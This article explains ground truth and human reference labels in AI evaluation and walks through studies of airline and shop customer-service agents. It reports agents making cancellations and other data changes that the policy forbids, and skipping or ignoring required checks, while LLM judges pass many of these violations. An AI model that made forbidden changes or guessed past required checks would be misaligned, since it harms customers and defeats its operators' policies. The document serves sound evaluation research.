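# Ground truth in AI evaluation: human reference labels and the record behind each verdict

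## What counts as ground truth, and where human labels come in

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, ground truth is the set of values that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system or another evaluator. If a model has to distinguish photographs of dogs and cats, the ground truth is a list that labels each photograph "dog" or "cat", and the model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the list. Evaluators score answers against the list even where it is wrong. If a photograph of a dog is mislabeled "cat", the correct answer counts as an error, and the accuracy score alone doesn't reveal the mislabeling.

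Much of what people now evaluate is longer and messier than a photograph. An AI agent, a language model that can use software tools such as a database search or a payment system, may spend an hour on one customer's problem. The evaluator then works from the transcript, the full record of the interaction, including messages, tool calls and tool results. Someone has to turn that record into verdicts, each of which answers one question about one item, for instance "complied with the refund policy: no". To keep verdicts consistent, evaluators write a rubric with criteria, rules for awkward cases and examples.

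Reading transcripts is slow, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to give verdicts on other systems' outputs. They then have to check whether the judge is right, usually by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts that people made on the same items under a stated procedure. The reference labels and that procedure together form the reference standard. The labels serve as ground truth for evaluating the judge, and the judge's verdicts then serve much the same purpose in evaluating the agent, so a mistake in the labels can carry through to both evaluations.

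### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely separate judgements of the same item agree, for example when two labellers read the same transcript or one labeller rereads it a month later. Validity is how well a judgement captures the property the evaluator wants to measure.

Labels can easily be reliable without being correct. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, and the agent ends the conversation by saying that the money is on its way. Three labellers read the messages and are asked whether the customer got the refund. All three say yes, and all three would say yes again next month. But the tool call that should have sent the payment returned an error, and no money moved. The labellers are wrong because they never saw the tool results, and a fourth labeller shown only the messages would probably have made the same mistake.

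People who make maps from satellite images know this problem well, because they often check their maps against experts' readings of sharper images. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) warns that experts can agree on an incorrect label, in which case accuracy is lower than agreement suggests. In one study it cites, of a patchy Amazonian landscape, experts agreed on 86% of labels on average, but on 92.1% for primary forest and 48.8% for second-growth forest. The average alone would not show that agreement was weakest for second-growth forest.

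When reference labels share the mistakes of the system under test, they inflate its score. In the same paper's simulation of water mapping, a classifier found 85% of the water, but it appeared to find nearly 89% when scored against reference data whose few errors fell on cases the classifier also got wrong. Much the same can happen with LLM judges. If an agent's confident closing message fools both the judge and the labellers, the judge's error is counted as a correct verdict.

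Reliability still matters. If two labellers give opposite answers to the same question, at most one of them is right, unless the rubric allows both. Low agreement therefore limits how valid the labels can be, though high agreement doesn't guarantee any level of validity.

Validity is harder to check because the judgement has to be compared with something, and sometimes nothing suitable exists. Health researchers faced this problem with questionnaires that ask patients about their own condition. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* defines criterion validity as the degree to which an instrument's scores adequately reflect a "gold standard", and reports that its expert panel found no gold standards for such questionnaires, except that a shortened questionnaire can be compared with the original long version. In all other cases, the panel wanted researchers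 to state in advance how strongly and in which direction a new instrument should correlate with others, and then test those predictions.

A question like "was the agent considerate?" seems to raise the same difficulty, because no instrument measures considerateness directly. Checking an LLM judge against a human panel on that question is like checking the short form of a questionnaire against the long form. Close agreement would show that the judge reproduces the panel's labels, but would leave open what those labels measure.

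### Where the terms come from

The phrase "ground truth" came into AI from aerial reconnaissance. In *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) found it in an 1833 poem, where it loosely meant a fundamental truth. The technical sense appears in American intelligence files from early 1964, where it meant finding out the actual state of the surface beneath an airborne sensor. Woodhouse could not establish who used it first. One file from that February lists what the term covered: hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, photographs and descriptions of the targets, airport logs, and an analysis of all the exposed materials in each target area. These records described a place in detail, whereas "ground truth" now often means a single word in a spreadsheet column.

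Civilian scientists were using the phrase "ground truth" by 1965 in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. By 1972 Roger Hoffer had noted in a NASA report that it had fallen out of favour, partly because the "truth" had sometimes been wrong due to errors in data collection. He preferred "surface observations", but the complaint had little effect. Woodhouse counted about 6,088 remote-sensing articles since 1965 that used the phrase in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and another 27,348 in other disciplines, 22,302 of them in computer science and engineering. Over time the phrase lost its connection with the ground and came to cover any data that people consider accurate enough to calibrate or check an algorithm.

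Woodhouse would like everyone to stop using the term "ground truth". He points out that, in measurement theory, researchers in practice have an "accepted reference value", which comes from a method they trust more than the one they are testing. He allows one good use of the term, for things that fall into clear categories. For example, a person standing in a field can tell whether it is wheat.

His counterexample, from Greenland, concerns validity. Weather stations there measure albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, over at most 346 square metres, while a satellite pixel covers around 214,000. Ryan and colleagues, whose work Woodhouse cites, used a drone to measure albedo at scales between the two and found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%. Researchers had often attributed discrepancies between station and satellite readings to the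 satellite, because they took the station reading as the truth. The stations were accurate about their own patch, but that patch was the wrong one to use for a regional climate model.

The other family of terms comes from medicine. "Gold standard" was a monetary term before doctors borrowed it. In *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle*, Brodsky and Lichtenstein (2020) link its spread through the social sciences to a 1979 medical editorial on the lack of any such standard for measuring whether patients follow their treatment. They distinguish five current meanings, including praise, aspiration and marketing. The meaning closest to the monetary origin is "the best tool available at the present time", but many readers take the term to mean "perfect".

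*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, addresses the ambiguity by distinguishing a clinical reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, from a gold standard, which would be free of error. Under the guideline, researchers should also describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, justify their choice where alternatives exist, and report how they handled indeterminate results. Medical AI has begun to follow this approach. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* reports that the 2024 update of CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard" and requires authors to report their annotators' qualifications and training.

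The terms "gold standard" and "ground truth" don't yet have settled meanings. A dental editorial, *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, uses "gold standard" for the most accurate method and "ground truth" for the reference values used for comparison. The distinction between method and values is worth keeping, whatever terms are used, because two teams can have identical labels while only one knows how they were produced.

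### Kinds of ground truth for AI systems

Evaluators can take ground truth from several sources, and the questions they can settle depend on the source. The example here is an airline's refund agent.

The simplest case is a measured end state. If an agent is asked to refund a booking, the evaluator checks the booking database after the run for a refund of the right amount against the right booking. This establishes whether the agent made the refund, but not how. An agent that looked through another passenger's file before issuing the correct refund leaves the same booking record as one that behaved properly. The evaluator also chooses which parts of the database to check, and will miss side effects elsewhere.

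An executable test is a program that checks the system's output and returns pass or fail. It suits software best. For example, if an agent has to write code that computes refunds, a test can run the code on a hundred bookings and compare the results with the expected amounts. The test is easy to repeat and treats every submission alike. But passing shows that the output is correct only for the requirements the test's author foresaw, and a faulty test can fail good work.

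With an answer key, the evaluator stores the right response to each question in advance and compares the model's responses with it. This works for questions with one short answer, such as "Which fare class allows a full refund?" A key would be of little use for "Explain to this passenger why she can't have a refund", which has many acceptable answers. The key also records someone's earlier verdicts, which can be wrong.

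Some questions, such as whether the agent misled the passenger about her legal rights, require a person who understands the material. A lawyer can read the exchange in context and notice a problem that nobody thought to write a test for. The resulting label records what one qualified person concluded from the material they saw. On its own, it can't show whether a second lawyer would agree.

A panel exposes disagreement and reduces the effect of one member's lapse of attention. It can't correct an error that all its members share or supply evidence that none of them saw, as with the three labellers above. If the evaluator keeps only the majority's answer, a 5–0 verdict looks the same as a 3–2 verdict.

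The remaining kind is a later real-world outcome, such as the passenger reopening the case or a regulator upholding her complaint. Outcomes provide information that no reader of the transcript had, but they arrive late and incompletely. A passenger who never learns that the agent misled her won't complain, and a complaint may have causes unrelated to the agent. An outcome can also make a decision look wrong when it was right given what the agent knew at the time. For example, a refund granted in good faith may turn out months later to have gone to a fraudster.

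The choice among these can change what a system learns or what a score means. *The problem with the ‘truth’* gives the example of AI that looks for endometriosis on MRI scans. Developers could have an expert radiologist label the scans, and the model would then learn to replicate that radiologist's opinion. Or they could use what surgeons found, with or without laboratory examination of the tissue, which is the historical reference standard for the disease. But surgery and tissue examination have known limitations, and clinicians are unsure what the gold standard now is. A model could match the radiologist closely and the surgical findings poorly, or the reverse, even if both scores were calculated correctly.

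### Why long interactions lead back to people

In a short task, one check often covers nearly everything the evaluator cares about. In the refund conversation, though, much of what matters happens before the end. The policy may require the agent to verify the passenger's identity before opening her booking, to mention a cheaper alternative, and to stop pressing her to take a voucher once she has declined. The booking record contains none of this. An executable test could check whether the agent verified her identity before the lookup, and evaluators should probably automate such checks when they can. It is harder to write code that decides whether a third mention of the voucher amounted to pressure.

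Conversations also branch. The passenger's sixth message depends on the agent's fifth, so two runs of the same task can diverge early and both end acceptably. An answer key written in advance can't include every acceptable path. The meaning of one step may also depend on a much earlier one. For example, "yes, go ahead" near the end counts as consent only if the agent described the charge correctly forty messages before.

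So the evaluator needs a reader who can compare the whole transcript with the rubric. An LLM judge can do this at a scale that people can't match, but it can't be used to verify its own accuracy, and a second LLM judge may miss the same things. For questions that no end state or test can settle, evaluators usually have only human labels to check the judge against, which is a reason to use them even before establishing how good they are.

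### The argument that people construct every ground truth

Because human labels rest on choices about questions, categories and evidence, "truth" may not be the right word for them. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that the word is misleading. In their view, every ground truth is a human construction because people decide which sources of knowledge count, how to interpret observations, which values to record and who may validate them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They apply this argument to sensor readings and synthetic data as well as to labels from experts and crowds.

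A telling example is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* dataset (1987), which machine-learning researchers have used for decades. It describes 8,124 hypothetical specimens from 23 species, using information from an Audubon Society field guide. The guide sorted species into three groups: definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and of unknown edibility and not recommended. The dataset has only two groups because its compiler counted the unknown species as poisonous.

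The dataset's own page discloses the merger. But the label column holds only "edible" and "poisonous", and none of the 22 descriptive features names the species, so a user can't simply look up the doubtful mushrooms in the field guide. If a researcher trains a classifier on the file and it classifies a doubtful mushroom as edible, the researcher will record an error. The classifier may indeed be wrong, but the field guide left that mushroom's edibility unknown, and the dataset gives it the same label as a mushroom known to kill. Högberg and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many published conclusions would have been different with all three classes, so the example shows that the merger lost information, but whether it did any damage is a guess.

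Högberg and colleagues consider an objection that a working engineer might raise, that such datasets are just the best representations of natural facts that anyone has. They answer that a careful look at the steps behind any dataset reveals points where a different choice would have produced a different dataset. That seems right, but it proves less than they suggest, because people can choose the question, the categories and the instrument without choosing the answer. Somebody decided to ask whether the airline paid the refund rather than whether the passenger was satisfied. Given that question, the bank statement can show that a label is false, and no discussion among labellers will change the statement. Their own evidence relies on facts of this kind. They cite MRI data whose undocumented processing made a problem artificially easy, so that performance dropped by 47% on newly collected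 scans. The drop counts against the first dataset only because the new scans better represent the work the model is meant to do.

Two other objections are weaker. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same image, and a single radiologist can read it differently on different occasions, which is hard to reconcile with the objection that experts are always right or simply record what is there. A larger dataset can also repeat an earlier labeling decision, contrary to the objection that more data would solve the problem. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset* describes 61,069 hypothetical mushrooms from 173 species, more than seven times as many mushrooms as the original dataset, and again groups the species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones.

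Another objection is that documenting all these choices takes too much work. Högberg and colleagues admit that it takes some work and insist that it is necessary, but they don't estimate how much. The amount surely varies. Adding a third letter to the mushroom file's label column would have taken almost no work. They also recommend building several ground truths for one problem and scoring a system on each, which could multiply the labelling work, and a team running a quick internal test may reasonably decide not to do it.

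Even after these objections, anyone who uses a ground truth still has to say what it is for. Högberg and colleagues use the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a ground truth is dependable only in a given context. In measurement terms, this is closer to validity than to agreement between labellers. They describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When its developers assigned the same pixels to five broader classes, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on the use. Someone choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, needs to know whether the broader classes group safe terrain with terrain that could wreck it.

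On this view, some labels are still wrong, and labels can still be ranked as better or worse, but only for a stated use. "Poisonous" is a sensible label for a mushroom that nobody has confirmed is safe if someone is deciding whether to eat it. The same label is useless to a researcher testing whether a classifier can distinguish mushrooms known to be poisonous from those whose safety is uncertain, and the researcher can't recover that distinction from the file.

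## One labelling exercise from start to finish

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy doesn't allow this, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway and the conversation ends politely. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored this conversation with three automated methods and got three different answers. A check of the final database failed the agent. An LLM judge that read the transcript passed it. A rule-based check, which uses no model, classified the cancellation as a "premature commitment", Im's term for a data change that the policy didn't allow.

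Comparing the three methods can't show which is right. Im and a colleague therefore labelled 120 conversations by hand, and Im published their labels along with the rubric and the reasons for the disputed verdicts. The study is a small preprint by a single author, but its published record is detailed enough to follow the labelling from start to finish.

### The forbidden cancellation

The fictional airline comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *τ²-Bench*. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and the agent can look up and change records in a mock database of 2,000 reservations. The agent also receives a policy in ordinary prose. If the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip, the policy allows a cancellation under any of four conditions: the customer booked within the past 24 hours, the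 airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. The cancellation tool works even if none of these conditions holds, and under the policy the agent must check them itself.

In the task behind Im's example, the booking is between one and two days old, and the customer claims that someone has already approved the cancellation. The conversation establishes none of the four conditions.

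The end-state check failed the agent for cancelling a reservation, because the correct actions for this task leave the database unchanged. Each tau2-bench task comes with a list of correct actions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, explains that software replays these actions on a fresh copy of the database. The agent succeeds only if it left its own copy in exactly the same state and told the customer every fact the task requires.

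The judge, a small OpenAI model called gpt-4.1-mini, had much less information. It read the messages and tool calls but not the policy or the list of correct actions. Im chose this arrangement because companies commonly judge agents from transcripts alone, with no record of the right outcome for comparison.

The rule-based check uses the benchmark's list to determine whether the task called for a change to the data, and compares that with whether the agent made one. If the agent made a change when the task called for none, the check records a premature commitment. If the agent made no change when the task called for one, it records a missed action. Otherwise the agent passes, even if the task called for one kind of change and the agent made another.

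Both database checks can also pass an agent that behaved badly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a similar airline task in which a customer wanted to cancel a basic-economy ticket without insurance. The agent should have refused, but it promised to cancel. The conversation ended before it called the tool, so the database didn't change and the agent got full marks. Im's rule-based check would have passed it for the same reason.

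### From 2,160 episodes to 120 packets

Im calls each conversation an episode. There were 50 airline tasks and 40 online shop tasks. Im ran each task three times with every combination of two agent models and four levels of safeguards against forbidden changes, which gave 2,160 episodes.

Two people could hardly read that many transcripts, so Im drew 120 by stratified sampling, which means dividing the episodes into groups and drawing some from each. The groups depended on the domain (airline or shop), the level of safeguards, and the pattern of disagreement among the automated evaluators. Grouping by disagreement matters because 52.6% of the episodes passed all three evaluators (the judge, the end-state check and the rule-based check), and with a simple random sample the labellers would have spent about half their time on those.

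A sample drawn this way doesn't have the same mix of episodes as the full set. Im therefore weighted each labelled episode by the number of episodes it represented, and the weights add up to 2,160. The study's weighted percentages are estimates for all 2,160 episodes, while a plain count, such as 11 forbidden changes, describes only the 120 labelled ones.

For each episode the labellers received an evidence packet, which contained:

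- the airline's or shop's policy
- the customer's situation
- the full transcript
- every tool call that changed data, with its result
- a statement of whether the data had in fact changed

The packet left out the name of the agent model, the level of safeguards, the benchmark's correct actions and the verdicts of all the automated evaluators. A labeller who knew that the end-state check had failed an episode might have looked for a reason to agree.

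An audit before labelling found that the software had cut off some tool results in the packets, so Im fixed the fault and rebuilt every packet. A similar fault affected one of the experiment's safeguards, a model that had to approve each change to the data. The model kept rejecting a legitimate change to a shop order because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. It received only the first 800 characters of the tool result, and the order's status began at character 950. A labeller given the same shortened text could have made the same mistake.

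The statement about whether the data had changed protects labellers from the mistake in the earlier refund example. But the rule-based check takes the same fact from the same log, so an error in the log would affect both the labels and the check. The labels are independent of the check on whether the data should have changed, which the labellers had to work out from the policy.

### Three questions and two labellers

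The labellers answered three yes-or-no questions about each episode. The task question was whether the agent had handled a legitimate request correctly, or properly refused or redirected an illegitimate one. The policy question was whether the agent had avoided breaking the policy. The decision question was whether the agent had changed data when it should have and left them alone otherwise.

The answers often match, but they can differ. In one example from the rubric, the agent confirms a request correctly and then applies it to the wrong item. The rubric's answers are "no" for the task, "yes" for policy and "no" for the decision. A single pass-or-fail label would not have distinguished this episode from one in which the agent broke the policy.

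Im used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft the initial rubric (version 1.2), but no model produced any of the labels. The rubric told labellers to rely only on the policy and the evidence in the packet, not on what they expected agents to do in general. They had to check what the policy permitted, then whether its conditions held, and then what the agent had done. Five further rules covered awkward endings and actions, such as a customer leaving before the agent can act or a tool call failing.

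The two labellers were Im and a product manager for AI services at the same company who had no part in designing the study. They practised on one episode from outside the sample, froze the rubric, and then each labelled all 120 episodes separately. The table shows how often their answers matched, along with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

| Question | Same answer (of 120) | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
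|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 101 | 0.842 | 0.686 |
| Decision to change data | 90 | 0.750 | 0.477 |
| Policy, first round | 78 | 0.650 | 0.317 |
| Policy, second round | 89 | 0.742 | 0.306 |

In the first round, the labellers disagreed about policy in 42 of the 120 episodes. Both had read the same policy and transcripts, so missing evidence doesn't explain the disagreements.

The policy itself may explain some of the disagreement. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that gaps in tau2-bench's policies left more than one reasonable reading in 7 of the 50 airline tasks. For instance, the airline doesn't allow changes to basic-economy flights, but it lets those customers upgrade to a higher cabin. The policy has no rule on whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. When the benchmark's maintainers revised the tasks, they allowed this workaround in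 one task and refused it in another, without changing the policy. Two careful labellers could disagree about such a case without either making a mistake. Im didn't measure how many of the 42 disagreements were of this kind.

### Narrowing the question and settling the rest

Im had decided in advance what to do if agreement was low. The two labellers met once to discuss the criteria and agreed to judge policy compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation. An agent that made a mistake and corrected it before the end would now count as compliant. The revised rubric became version 1.3. Both labellers then separately answered the policy question again for all 120 episodes, and Im ran no further rounds to raise agreement.

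Raw agreement rose from 0.650 to 0.742, but kappa fell from 0.317 to 0.306 because both labellers answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. The labellers also had an easier question to answer in the second round. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it, but on a literal reading of the new criterion, an agent that skips this step and makes the right change still complies. The second-round labels are therefore a better guide to whether the agent left things in an acceptable state than to whether it followed the procedure.

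After the second policy round, the labellers still disagreed on 80 of the 360 labels, spread over 62 episodes. They settled these in a meeting by rechecking the evidence, and wrote a justification for each label they chose. They kept their original labels alongside the final ones, so a reader can see which verdicts began as disagreements.

The labellers changed one rule during this meeting. In seven episodes, the customer had fully confirmed a request and then ended the conversation before the agent carried it out. The labellers decided that the agent still had to complete the request, so leaving it undone was a wrong decision. They applied this rule to all seven episodes.

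They could have left a label unresolved, but never did. Cao found gaps in the airline policy, so this may mean they sometimes picked one reasonable reading where the policy supported two. In the final labels, 68 episodes had a "yes" for the task, 83 for policy, 67 for the decision and 55 for all three. Im froze these labels before comparing any automated evaluator with them, and later released them with the packets, both sets of original labels, the written justifications and version 1.3 of the rubric.

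### What the labels revealed about the judge

The automated scores showed a problem before anyone had labelled an episode. Im asked the judge for two verdicts on every episode, and they matched 98.2% of the time. But the judge agreed with the end-state check on only 56.2% of episodes. Most of the disagreements were over episodes that the judge passed and the end-state check failed. The check failed 1,007 episodes, and the judge passed 929 of them. The judge's verdicts were very reliable, but this comparison alone couldn't establish whether they were valid, because the end-state check might have been wrong.

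The labels mostly supported the end-state check. On the task question, it matched the labellers' verdict in an estimated 81.8% of all episodes, against 58.4% for the judge. The judge barely improved on answering "yes" every time, which would have matched 56.8%. Nearly all the judge's errors were lenient. It passed an agent that the labellers would fail in an estimated 39.9% of episodes, and did the opposite in 1.8%. The end-state check was more often too harsh, failing agents that the labellers would pass in 11.2% of episodes and passing agents that they would fail in 7.0%.

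The 120 episodes included 11 forbidden changes like the airline cancellation. The judge passed all 11 in the main experiment, and so did a second version that received the policy. Im had shortened the long transcripts of 57 episodes to save space, which might have been part of the reason. Im ran both versions again on the full text. This time the judge without the policy passed 10 of the 11, and the judge with the policy still passed all of them.

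The judges also included two stronger OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the results for all the judges on full transcripts, with the two database checks for comparison. A "wrong decision" is an episode in which the labellers answered "no" to the decision question, and a "fully correct" episode is one in which they answered "yes" to all three.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
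|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini, no policy | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1, no policy | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| End-state check | 0 | 40 | 9 |

The rule-based check was bound to get a perfect score on forbidden changes because of how Im defined them. An episode counted as a forbidden change if the labellers judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the benchmark didn't expect, and the check looks for exactly such unexpected changes. The end-state check had a similar advantage, because an unexpected change will normally leave the database in the wrong state. The judges had no such advantage, so their results on these 11 episodes are some evidence of how well they detect forbidden changes.

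The 53 wrong decisions are a fairer test for the rule-based check, because the labellers identified them without seeing the benchmark's correct actions. The check caught 24, including 13 in which the agent failed to make a necessary change. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change when one was due but got the content or the timing wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, but it also failed more of the fully correct episodes. Im found no significant difference between the two in overall agreement with the labels, though the sample was too small to show that they are equally good.

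Adding the policy made GPT-5.6 Sol catch all 11 forbidden changes, but it then failed 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Im concludes that the policy made the model stricter without making it better at telling good episodes from bad. The numbers fit that conclusion, but there may be a second cause. The labellers had agreed to forgive mistakes that the agent corrected before the end of the conversation, while the judge had the policy document but not their rubric. If the judge failed agents for mistakes they later corrected, some of those 40 verdicts would reflect a different standard of compliance. Im didn't test this, and an obvious next experiment would be to give the judge version 1.3 of the rubric.

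### How far the labels can carry these findings

The labellers were less independent than two strangers would be. Im designed the evaluators, ran the experiments, labelled every episode and wrote up the results. The packets hid each evaluator's verdict, but Im still knew the purpose of the study. The second labeller was a colleague, and Im acknowledges that someone from outside the company would have been more independent. The two labellers' frequent disagreement in the first round suggests that neither was simply following the other, but they could still have shared assumptions common at their company.

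The meeting to settle disagreements is another possible source of bias, because one of its two participants was the study's author. Im checked for this by dropping all 80 adjudicated labels and repeating the comparison with only the labels on which the labellers had already agreed. The main results hardly changed. The rule-based check's lead over the judge went from 18.2 to 18.6 percentage points on the task question and from 13.4 to 12.9 on the decision question. Ten of the 11 forbidden changes remained, and the judge passed all ten, with or without the policy.

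This is good evidence that the adjudicated labels didn't produce the main findings. But it doesn't rule out mistakes that both labellers made, and dropping disputed labels also removes many of the hardest cases. The remaining labels for the policy question come from the second round, after the labellers had met and narrowed the criterion, so unlike the others, they aren't independent of discussion.

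The policy results are much weaker than the rest. After weighting, the end-state check, the rule-based check and the two versions of the original judge each matched between 59.5% and 67.2% of the policy labels. Answering "compliant" every time would have matched 68.8%. No two of the four differed significantly, and their order changed when Im removed the adjudicated labels. Im therefore makes no claim about which evaluator is best at detecting policy violations.

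## Deciding what is judged and what the labellers see

When Im's two labellers narrowed their policy question, they moved from judging how the agent behaved towards judging what it left behind. Every labelling project has to decide which of these to judge, how much of the transcript one verdict covers, and what material the labellers get. If evaluators don't make these choices before labelling starts, each labeller will make them privately, and some later disagreements will come from people answering different questions.

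### How much one verdict covers

A verdict can cover a single message, a turn (a user message or tool result plus the agent's response), a whole transcript, or only the end state. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, adds a larger unit, the population of transcripts. This unit suits questions such as whether agents that reason longer succeed more often.

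Whether a labeller records a refusal can depend on how much of the transcript they judge. An agent may decline a step in one message and carry it out ten messages later. A labeller who judges only the first message will correctly record a refusal, while one who reads to the end will correctly record that the agent did the work. Dubois and colleagues therefore classified whole transcripts and gave partial refusals their own category. Other questions need less text, such as whether a tool timed out, which a labeller can tell from a single tool call.

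Small units make a fault easier to locate but also easier to count twice. Suppose an agent makes a forbidden booking change in one turn and in the next tells the customer it's done. *CAST* (2026), which trains tool-using agents with critiques of their actions, shows its judge the history up to the current turn and tells it not to flag a follow-up response for a violation in an earlier one. The judge must also ignore a poor choice of tool that breaks no rule. People labelling turn by turn need similar instructions, or some will count one violation where others count two.

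The unit being judged also changes the violation rate. If an agent changes ten bookings in one run and one change breaks the policy, the rate is 10% of calls but 100% of transcripts. *NOMOS* (2026) counts violations per state-changing call and leaves out calls that only read data. It tests a gate, a program that blocks forbidden calls before they run. Blocked calls never reach the transcript, so with the gate on, the rate covers only the calls that got through.

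### Result and conduct

An end-state check can't distinguish an agent that looked up the relevant facts from one that guessed right. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents guess right. It defines a near-miss as a run that ends in the correct state even though the agent changed data without first looking up something the policy depends on. In one airline task, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says it was made that morning, which would put it within the 24 hours the policy allows. Some agents cancel without checking the date. The customer is telling the truth, so the database ends up right, but if the customer had lied, these agents would have made a forbidden cancellation.

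To find such runs, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into small programs that each guard one kind of state-changing call. For every such call in a finished transcript, they ran the guard and noted which data it had to look up. They then searched the transcript before the call for that lookup or another that would have given the agent the same information. If they found none, they counted a near-miss.

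They ran six models as agents on a corrected version of tau2-bench's airline tasks, with four attempts at each of the 50 tasks.

| Agent model | Runs with a state-changing call (of 200) | Near-misses as a share of all runs | Near-misses as a share of runs with a state-changing call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-chat | 98 | 8.5% | 17.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 97 | 7.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 85 | 6.0% | 14.0% |
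| Claude-Sonnet4 | 116 | 7.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 4.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 6.1% | 8.4% |

The study's main finding, a near-miss rate of 8% to 17%, comes from the last column. It is the share of runs, not calls, that skipped a check but still ended correctly. Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution about Qwen's low figure because that model used state-changing tools far more readily than the others, even where the policy forbade it, which enlarges the denominator.

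Later work counts calls instead of runs, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes this difference from the original definition. *PolicyGuide* (2026), also counting calls, found that an agent with no added safeguards had skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of the state-changing calls in its successful airline runs and 47.6% of those in retail. Comparing the 25.4% with GPT5-chat's 17.3% wouldn't show which agent was more careless, because the two figures have different units, denominators and guard programs.

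Rabinovich and colleagues used human labels to decide which search method to trust. One author labelled about 200 runs from each of two agents by hand and found near-misses in 7% of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude-Sonnet4 reproduced these labels exactly. Code written by GPT5.1-Codex flagged 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of the other's, because it often failed to find lookups that were there. The exact match rests on only about 28 near-misses, roughly 14 per agent, all identified by one person with a stake in the method. The most commonly skipped lookup was also one that the researchers had made possible by adding a flight-status tool to the benchmark.

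The method shows that the agent had the information, but not that the agent used it. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work under long company handbooks, describes some agents that skip a check and carry on as if it had passed, and others that run the check, retrieve every fact they need and then ignore the result. A labeller judging conduct needs a separate question for each failure.

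A tool's success message doesn't show that an action was allowed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that 78% of the failures observed in a low-cost agent on the airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool error. A labeller who assumes that a run without tool errors is compliant may pass many of these failures.

An agent that complies with policy can also be marked as failing. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) describes an airline run marked as faulty because the agent had called a tool named "think", which didn't exist, even though it had followed every airline rule. The run therefore fails on tool use but passes on policy compliance.

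### Several questions in place of one "success" label

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists some of the errors in a set of airline runs. One agent refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions set the amount at $100. Another, serving a customer with a budget of $1,000, charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. A single "failed" label would group these runs with one in which the agent gave up and changed nothing.

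Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 transcripts for *AgentRewardBench*, each showing an agent working on a website, on tasks ranging from online shopping to IT administration. For each transcript, a labeller recorded whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it had looped through actions that made no progress. An agent that buys the requested product and several others has achieved the goal and caused side effects. An agent that keeps clicking a disabled button has looped, even if it later finishes the task.

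The six labellers were experts who researched web agents. They saw the goal, screenshots, the agent's actions and its written reasoning, and could open the website environment when the screenshots weren't enough. They settled disagreements by discussion. In total they produced 3,906 yes-or-no answers.

The benchmarks' own scoring programs were too strict, recognising only 55.9% of the runs that the experts labelled successful. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that correctly answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence could still fail, because the program accepted only the park's name. Such errors affected some agents more than others and reversed the order of two. The experts gave the agent based on GPT-4o a success rate of 31.3% and the one based on Qwen2.5-VL 22.3%, while the programs gave them 16.3% and 19.5%.

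Separate questions also show that an LLM judge can be much more reliable on one question than on another. When a judge based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a run for repetition, the experts agreed 82.8% of the time, but when it flagged a side effect, they agreed only 14.0% of the time. A judge based on GPT-4o caught 91.7% of the side effects, but only 7.7% of its side-effect flags were correct. The two judges had similar success scores, so anyone who chose between them on those scores alone would have missed these differences.

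The side-effect labels may be inconsistent, though. Lù and colleagues had a second person label one agent's runs on one of the five benchmarks, and the two labellers agreed on success 89.3% of the time. That figure doesn't cover side effects or repetition. The side-effect question asks about actions that "could lead to" harm, and labellers may differ on how remote a possibility counts, so inconsistent labels could partly explain the judges' poor results. Each question needs its own agreement figure, as in Im's study.

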